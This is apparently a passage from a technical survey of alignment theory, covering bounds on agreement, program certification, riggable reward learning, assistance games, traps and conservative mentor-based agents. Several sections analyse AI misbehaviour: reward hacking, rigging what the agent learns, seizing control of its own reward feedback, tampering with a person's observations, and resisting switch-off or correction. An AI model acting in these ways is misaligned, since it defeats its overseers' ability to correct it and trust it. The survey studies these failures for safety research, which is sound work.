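The next table gives Nayebi's bounds with constants omitted. The numbers are for one person, one assistant and five objectives, with $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$ and $\nu=0.5$, except in the last row, where $\nu$ is tiny, about $e^{-D}$.

| Agents and method | Bound | $D=10$ | $D=1{,}000$ | $D=2^{50}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, any method | At least $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits | 66 | 66 | 66 |
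| Unbounded, beliefs end no further apart than they began | At least $MN^2(\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Unbounded, each bit has a limited effect on beliefs and the agents first construct a common prior | At least $MN^2(D\nu+\log(1/\varepsilon))$ bits | 166 | 10,000 | $10^{16}$ |
| Unbounded, Nayebi's algorithm | At most $MN^2D+M^3N^7/(\varepsilon\delta)^2$ messages | 160 million | 160 million | $2\times10^{16}$ |
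| Bounded, agents estimate one another's beliefs by sampling | At least $Me^D$ rounds of sampling | 110,000 | $10^{435}$ | Over $10^{10^{14}}$ |

For unbounded agents, the number of states matters only in the third and fourth rows. In the third, it dominates once $D\nu$ exceeds $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, which happens here at seven states. In the fourth, the precision term dominates until there are about 8 million states, which is how many 23 yes-or-no facts can distinguish. The precision term also grows 128-fold each time the number of agents doubles.

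Nayebi also gives an upper bound on the computation for bounded agents that must be nearly indistinguishable from ideal Bayesians. Even with two agents, a common prior, one objective and $\varepsilon=\delta=\tfrac12$, the bound is about $10^{10^{13}}$ operations. Because this is an upper bound for one method, it doesn't show that agreement requires that much computation.

### Are human values as hard as the worst case?

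Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that designers should seek agreement on a small list of objectives. A companion paper proposes a small set of objectives meant to keep a machine open to correction. In reward hacking, a machine scores well on an objective while doing badly by what people meant. Nayebi argues that bounded agents in large state spaces cannot avoid this because they will miss some rare and harmful states, and recommends concentrating on the states where errors would be most dangerous.

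The bound for any method is less demanding than this conclusion suggests, because it grows only in proportion to $M$. For two agents and 1,000 separate values, it is about 13,300 bits. A person who answered one yes-or-no question every five seconds could supply that many bits in about 18 hours. The bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of values is astronomical, for instance if every state of the world needs its own objective.

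The proof in the earlier version, Nayebi (2025), *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, uses an artificial example in which each agent holds a random whole number for each objective, and the objective is proportional to the sum of these numbers. No number helps predict another, so the agents have to communicate all of them. Human values are unlikely to be so unrelated. For example, someone who likes milk in tea probably likes it in coffee too.

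The example also doesn't justify the factor $N^2$, which comes from counting the bits for every pair of agents separately. Each agent could instead send its rounded number to one coordinator, who would send back the total, using roughly $2N\log(N/\varepsilon)$ bits per objective. With 100 agents and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about 2,000 bits, compared with 33,000 for $N^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The difference hardly matters for one person and one assistant.

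The exponential bound for bounded agents concerns the difficulty of detecting a rare state. The two priors differ only by about $e^{-D}$, and an agent has to draw about $e^D$ samples to detect the difference. With priors this close, the average of any $f_j$ differs by at most $\nu/2$, so the agents agree to within any practical $\varepsilon$ before they receive any private information. The difference can matter only if they learn that the rare state may have occurred. This is a good reason to study rare disasters directly, but we can infer little from it about how hard it is to learn an ordinary preference, such as whether someone prefers tea.

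There can also be far less to learn than the number of states suggests. Fifty features that are each present or absent give $2^{50}$ states. If each feature adds its own amount to the reward, there are only 50 weights to estimate, and Zhu and colleagues' bound on the amount of feedback depends on the number of features. If any two features can also interact, as milk and lemon do, there are 1,275 weights. Interactions among three features raise the total to 20,875. The total reaches $2^{50}$ only if every combination of features can have its own effect.

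In the 2025 version, Nayebi recognises that such structure helps. If the agents' beliefs are about independent yes-or-no facts, a program can sample from them in time proportional to the number of facts, even after learning some of the answers. Nayebi doubts that real problems are that simple and leaves open which ones come close enough. Human preferences are surely more structured than the worst case, but a learner can exploit that structure only if its hypothesis class includes it. A class that leaves out interactions between the things a person values would exclude that person's actual preferences.

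Agreement also differs from value learning. All the agents use the same functions $f_j$ and disagree only about the state, so the state has to include what the person wants. The agreement criterion is symmetrical, so the agents would meet it just as well if the person adopted the assistant's opinion.

### When the rules are already known

Nayebi's agents have to communicate because they start with different beliefs and information. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026) proves a theorem that shows how much difficulty remains when the rules are fully known. The paper considers a gatekeeper that decides which programs may run. Suppose the assistant writes small programs to manage the household, and none may ever empty the bank account. The gatekeeper has an exact statement of this rule and can read and test each program with no time limit. To approve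 a program, it needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

One program might check the even numbers from 4 upwards and empty the account if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it means proving the conjecture. More generally, a program can simulate any other program and empty the account if that program halts. If every safe program had a certificate, a machine could confirm that a program never halts whenever this is true, which Turing's theorem shows is impossible.

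Violations of this rule are easier to confirm, because the gatekeeper only has to run the program until the account is empty. For two other rules, evidence cannot settle either side completely:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever a secret is | No | No |
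| Answer every request eventually | No | No |

If a checker is $n$ bits long and never approves an unsafe program, it also fails to approve some safe program of about $n$ bits. This program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker accepts, and empties the account if it finds one. Finding one would mean that the checker had approved an unsafe program, so the search never ends and the account is safe.

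If programs may run for only $T$ steps, the gatekeeper can decide every case by running the program in isolation and watching it. In the worst case, a checker that is always correct cannot be much faster. The proof resembles the argument about the person who always gives the less likely answer. A program can run the checker on itself and then break the rule if and only if the checker approves. Any checker that finishes early enough for the program to do this is wrong about it, so a correct checker needs about $T$ steps, apart from the overhead of simulation. If memory is limited instead of time, checking by running the program can still take too long. A program with 100 bits of memory can pass through $2^{100}$ configurations before it repeats one, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

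The theorem does not rule out a sound partial checker, which never approves a forbidden program but may reject or fail to decide some safe ones. Let $P$ be the set of permitted programs and $O$ the smaller set that the gatekeeper must approve. The gatekeeper needs only a set $A$ that it can check, with

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P$$

If the household needs only programs from a short list of simple templates, the gatekeeper can approve those and reject everything else. Similarly, the verifier for extensions to the Linux operating system rejects any extension it cannot prove safe. Designers can also choose rules that a finite record can confirm, such as "ask the person before making the first payment".

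Pérez-Acle ran simulations to see how often the difficulty arises. Among all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, sound checks certified that 98.2 per cent obeyed the rule against a forbidden action. In a sample of 2.2 million longer random programs, about 1.6 per cent broke that rule, and a 128-step test caught all of them. But every checker that stopped before the time limit was wrong about the program written to defeat it. The low error rates may not apply to an assistant that searches for programs the gatekeeper will approve, because it does not choose programs at random.

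## What changes when the learner acts while it learns?

The person in the running example drinks coffee in the morning, when they are half asleep, and tea in the afternoon. If their answers also depend on the time of day, an assistant that chooses when to ask can choose which answer it gets. An assistant that makes good coffee but often spoils the tea will score better if the answer is coffee, so it has a reason to ask in the morning.

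The results so far mostly leave out this problem, because the learner has nothing to gain from one answer over another. Dewey's agent does have something to gain, because the evidence it collects affects which utility functions are used to score the outcome. It can raise its score by serving better drinks or by arranging for different evidence.

### Rigging the answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define when a learner can do this. Their learning process is a rule that gives each candidate reward function $R$ a probability $P(R \mid h)$ after a complete history $h$. The agent picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

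$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R(h)$$

so the reward function it has learned by the end determines its score.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on which environment $\mu$ the agent is in:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can then reveal the environment but can't change which reward function goes with it. A process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does, and riggable otherwise.

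Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker and 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor, because banking is easier to do well in. The type of process depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

| The child's expectation | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Uninfluenceable |
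| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable |

In the second case, each answer has a probability of one half whichever parent the child asks. But if the parents disagree, the reward function depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the world settles it.

Now take the third case and add a cost of 1 for asking the mother, whichever career turns out to be right.

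| Parent asked | Value if banking is right | Value if medicine is right | What the child learns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banking is right | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Medicine is right | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 under both reward functions, but the child asks the mother because 9 is more than 1. To get the answer that is easier to satisfy, the child gives up value whichever career is right.

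Armstrong and colleagues proved that this sacrifice never happens with an unriggable process, and that for any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would produce it. They also proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The converse holds in a weaker sense. If the set of possible environments is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same average reward function after every history, so both lead to the same best behaviour.

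That process may use reward functions that nobody proposed. For the parents who answer independently, it can assign "one and a half times banker minus half of doctor" to the world where both say "banker". So an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse this rule and earn the reward if its opponent wins. The chance that its reward depends on white winning is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

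The researchers also trained agents on a small grid with a parent on each side, money to the north and a stethoscope to the south. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Without an answer it remained half committed to each career, so it took the money and expected a score of 4.9, but it scored −0.1 under the correct reward function. When the parents answered independently, the agent asked the father because he was closer, and expected 5.2. If the mother's answer is the correct one, it averaged 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that always asked her.

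Their remedy is to define the goal by what the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now has an incentive to write its own. That incentive disappears if the agent must maximise the function that would have been there had nobody switched it on, because tampering with the envelope reveals nothing about that function. This makes any learning process uninfluenceable, but someone has to choose the default. For the coffee drinker, choosing between breakfast and mid-afternoon largely decides the answer. Armstrong and colleagues add that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance.

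### Mistaking the message for the goal

An uninfluenceable learning process still depends on the agent interpreting its evidence correctly. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent learning about its goal from observations can never tell a message about the goal from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

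In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation), Cohen and Hutter explain the argument with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. An agent sees the number through a camera, and its reward has always matched both the number on the box and the number in the camera image. It can find out which one determines its reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera.

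The test can be worthwhile even if the agent strongly suspects that its reward depends on the number the box shows, not on what the camera sees. Say the box usually shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent. The agent loses at most one step's reward, or 0.6, by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can collect 1 instead of 0.6 at every later step, so the expected gain is about $0.01 \times 0.4 \times 999$, or 4. When the agent runs the test, its reward matches the number on the paper, and from then on it tries to control what the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter think that a sufficiently powerful agent would keep using energy to protect the camera until none was left for people.

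The argument assumes that the agent has no strong built-in belief in favour of the box, can test the alternatives with little loss, and can interfere with its feedback. For a value learner, the box corresponds to whether the person enjoyed the tea, and the camera to the rating they enter afterwards.

In 2026, a reader commenting on the announcement of AIXI Labs, a new AI safety organisation, objected to this way of posing the problem. The reader argued that people use reward as a signal to get the behaviour they want, but the theory behind AIXI treats reward as the goal itself, so it is no surprise that its agents ignore what the signal was for. The reader thought an assistance game was a better model.

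### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is. Writing $\theta$ for what the person wants, $a^P_t$ for the person's action and $a^A_t$ for the assistant's, both try to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_\theta(s_t, a^P_t, a^A_t)\Big]$$

A rating is now evidence about $\theta$ and has no value in itself. If the assistant presses the "good" button itself, the person is no happier, and the assistant learns nothing because it knows the rating is its own. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) argues that assistance games can remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the person's true reward.

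But the assistance game avoids the ambiguity between box and camera because its designer specifies that the person's messages are about $\theta$. Benavoli and colleagues model the game as the person sending a signal and the machine responding, and they assume that both sides know the probabilities of the person's possible utilities and errors. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* objects that assistance games take the person and the assistant as given. A real assistant may only have a terminal that someone types into, and it is unclear what a terminal's utility function is.

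Cohen and colleagues also considered assistance games, but the reader disputed their treatment, finding it strange to combine an agent of unlimited ability with the crudest possible signals from the person. People also know that everything they see comes through their eyes, and they still learn what others want. This is good evidence that such learning is possible, but it doesn't show which learners will succeed.

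An assistant can have reason to interfere with a person even when they share a reward function. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) finds that an assistant with private information may need to tamper with what the person sees in order to communicate that information. This can happen even when the person acts optimally and the assistant has otherwise equivalent actions that don't involve tampering. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a similar result, in which private information can lead even an aligned agent to resist being switched off.

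*The Oversight Game* also reports that choosing the assistant's best action is PSPACE-complete, and therefore at least as hard as any NP problem, even when actions have predictable effects. Approximations can still work well. For example, AssistanceZero gave effective help in the building game Minecraft, where the player could have more than $10^{400}$ goals. Building goals are definite, but *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if some human values are incommensurable, the utility function the assistant is trying to estimate doesn't exist.

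Another approach keeps a single agent but never shows it the true reward, as when an assistant serves guests who leave without commenting. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* notes that replacing the hidden reward with the agent's current estimate of it leaves expected utility unchanged but changes the meaning of regret. Regret compares the agent with one that knows the true environment from the start, and after the replacement that second agent would have to score its results as if it didn't know what the guests liked. A theory of regret therefore has to deal with the hidden reward directly.

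### Mistakes that nobody can undo

In a bandit problem, a learner that picks a bad drink loses one day's reward and can try something else the next day. Other mistakes are permanent. For example, a kitchen might have two unlabelled switches. One starts the kettle, which gives a reward of 1 a day from then on, and the other burns the house down, which gives 0 forever. If the learner touches neither, it also earns 0.

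The switches could be either way round, so there are two possible kitchens. Whatever the assistant does, even if it chooses at random, its chance of starting the kettle is at most one half in at least one of them. Its expected regret there is at least $T/2$ after $T$ days, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than $T$ in both. The second switch is a trap, and the possibility of traps rules out such a guarantee for environments in general.

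Textbook theory usually rules out traps by assuming that the learner can recover from anything. Without this assumption, researchers have to settle for a weaker standard. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reviews one called weak asymptotic optimality. It compares the agent at each moment with the best that any agent could do from the same situation, and requires the average shortfall to approach zero. An agent caught in a trap meets this standard, because no agent could do better from there. An algorithm called BayesExp meets it in every computable environment, but only by taking exploratory actions that it expects to be very harmful or dangerous.

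### A prior that prevents exploration

A learner can also fail by exploring too little. AIXI tries something new only if its prior makes the attempt seem worthwhile, and Leike and Hutter proved that with some universal priors it tries almost nothing new.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "always serve water", and any ordinary universal mixture of environments $\xi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent does anything else. The dogmatic prior is

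$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

It still gives every computable environment some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions, so no evidence can change the odds between them, and the posterior weight of $\nu$ remains $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, deviating from $\pi$ is worth at most

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\times 0 + \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}\times 1 < \varepsilon$$

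The agent therefore follows $\pi$ as long as the value of doing so under $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent is 95 per cent sure that serving anything other than water leads to disaster. If water is worth 0.1 a day, the agent may serve water forever to someone who would value tea at 1.

Solomonoff's predictor doesn't have this problem because its data arrive whatever it predicts, so a poor choice of programming language causes only a fixed number of extra errors. AIXI depends on its own actions for evidence, and the dogmatic prior keeps it from taking the actions that would correct that prior. AIXI learns the value of the policy it is following, but not of the alternatives.

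The languages that produce dogmatic priors are unnatural but hard to exclude by a formal rule. A limit on how many extra bits an ordinary computer's programs need to run on the dogmatic one would have to be very strict, since with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ they need only five. One could also require that the ordinary computer can simulate the dogmatic one with a short program, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone must still decide which computer counts as ordinary. The same construction works for Bayesian reinforcement learners in general if the designer can reweight the prior freely. Exceptions include learners that care only about the next reward, because threats about the future cannot deter them.

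### Pessimism with a mentor

If unlimited exploration is dangerous and a fixed prior may prevent it altogether, a learner could leave the exploring to someone it trusts. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that does this. It ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and keeps the top ones until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

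$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal M^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

where $\mathcal M^\beta$ is the set of models it kept and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ would earn in model $\nu$.

At each step, the agent also draws one model of the world and one model of its mentor at random from its posteriors, and calculates how well the modeled mentor would do in the modeled world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the agent lets the real mentor choose the action.

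Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking falls to zero. Their safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as the assistant taking over the rating button. With probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time by its own choice. Here $\mu_E$ is an imaginary world that matches the real one until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is its prior weight.

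The proof deliberately uses the same kind of hypothesis that makes a prior dogmatic. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ makes the same predictions as the truth, so the evidence can't count against it. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent considers. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. The designers don't need to know what $E$ is, as long as a program could recognise it from the agent's history within limits on time and memory.

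The class of models must contain the true world and these altered versions of it, and the class of mentors must contain the actual mentor. If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which should give the true world a much larger weight. The theorem doesn't rule out a disaster caused by the mentor, or limit how long the agent takes to match the mentor's performance. In general, the agent also isn't practical to compute. Cohen and Hutter mention an earlier result by Kosoy that does bound regret when there are traps, for an agent with an expert mentor and a finite set of models that contains the true world.

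The pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. For example, if one action earns a reward of 1, another earns one half, and the mentor chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the agent learns to favour the first. But the agent still pursues a reward, so it is safe only if every dangerous way of getting that reward is unprecedented.

### Imitation that asks when unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) removes the reward. Its learner tries only to act as a person would, and asks the person when its models of that person make different predictions. It ranks these models by posterior weight and keeps a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.2$, it keeps the first two models, since $0.3/0.9$ is above 0.2 and $0.1/1$ is not.

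The learner then gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask:

| | Tea | Coffee | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Learner | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

It therefore acts on its own only in ways that every plausible model of the person allows. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, $|\mathcal A|$ the number of actions and $w$ the prior weight of the true model, then

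$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\Big] \le S, \qquad S = \frac{|\mathcal A|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big)$$

This bound doesn't limit the total number of questions. If $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of cubes would be finite, but the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking. The bound does imply that the expected number of questions in $T$ steps is at most $S^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$, so questions become rarer.

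With probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, the true model always remains among those the learner considers plausible, and if it does, the learner's choices approach the person's. The remaining theorem shows that an event, such as a disaster, that would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge also remains unlikely with the learner in charge, provided the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it.

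Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner started with about half a million models of the agent and used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions per run, and no client quit. The theoretical guarantees are much weaker than these results. If all the models start with equal weight, the bound $S$ on the sum of cubes is about $2\times10^{50}$, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of this length. The theorem about disasters guarantees something over such a run only if the event's probability with the travel agent in charge is below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether the cubic dependence on $\alpha$ is necessary.

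The paper names two main weaknesses: the designers must estimate $w$ to choose $\alpha$, and the person's policy must be in the learner's class. A practical version could include only programs that run in linear time, and a real person may not match any of them. The grain of truth problem also returns if the person is trying to predict the learner. The learner's models might then all make the same wrong prediction, and the learner would act without asking.

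### Does competence come before alignment?

Wyeth argues in *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)* that these difficulties have a common source. Nobody can write down exactly how a machine should relate to the person it serves, so the machine has to learn it. A program can learn to recognise cats from a fixed set of pictures, but what a person wants varies so much between situations that a learner has to try things and see what happens. Doing this well takes competence, so the machine becomes competent enough to interfere with its own training before it has learned what the person wants, and perhaps before it has learned to care.

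Wyeth argues that a machine might become clever enough to resist correction while it is still learning what we want. This answers the common objection that a machine clever enough to resist would also be clever enough to know what we want. Developers will select machines that are good at surviving and being useful, but experience with traps wouldn't necessarily teach those machines not to disable people's means of correction, since doing so is a trap only from the people's point of view.

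The argument is informal, and Wyeth says a better version would state the trade-off between competence and safety as an equation. The step from interactive learning to competence is also questionable, because a mentor can do the exploring, as in the designs by Cohen and colleagues. Wyeth agrees that pessimistic agents offer some safety but thinks more should be possible, since people become kind without deferring to others all their lives. He also expects systems that only make predictions to interfere less with their training, though they would be less useful.

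One reader replied that alignment has several core problems, not one. The reader who favoured assistance games said that today's systems learn first from a huge body of human text, and then from rewards for short, separate tasks, which people can judge fairly easily. The reader thought this worked reasonably well as a way of sending signals. If that reader is right, much of what a machine knows about people comes from text rather than from its own experiments. Wyeth's concern would still apply to machines that keep learning over long tasks, when people can no longer judge each step.

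AIXI Labs intends to study the problem with versions of AIXI. It plans to analyse risks and safeguards in idealised agents, starting from Cohen's conservative designs, and then adapt the most promising safeguards to agents built on language models. It also hopes to strengthen the scientific case that superintelligence could be catastrophic. Its founders believe agents trained over long periods become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but say this claim needs a more rigorous basis.

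Others doubt it. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has argued that rewards shape a trained system's behaviour without becoming what the system pursues. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* drew a similar objection, that AIXI's goal is given by definition, so the theory can't explain how training might produce a different goal. Its author replied that a system rewarded across a very wide range of tasks would probably learn to pursue reward, but was not certain of this. The reader who favoured assistance games suggested making progress by finding a sequence of agents that play these games better and better, until one starts to ignore what the person's signals mean.
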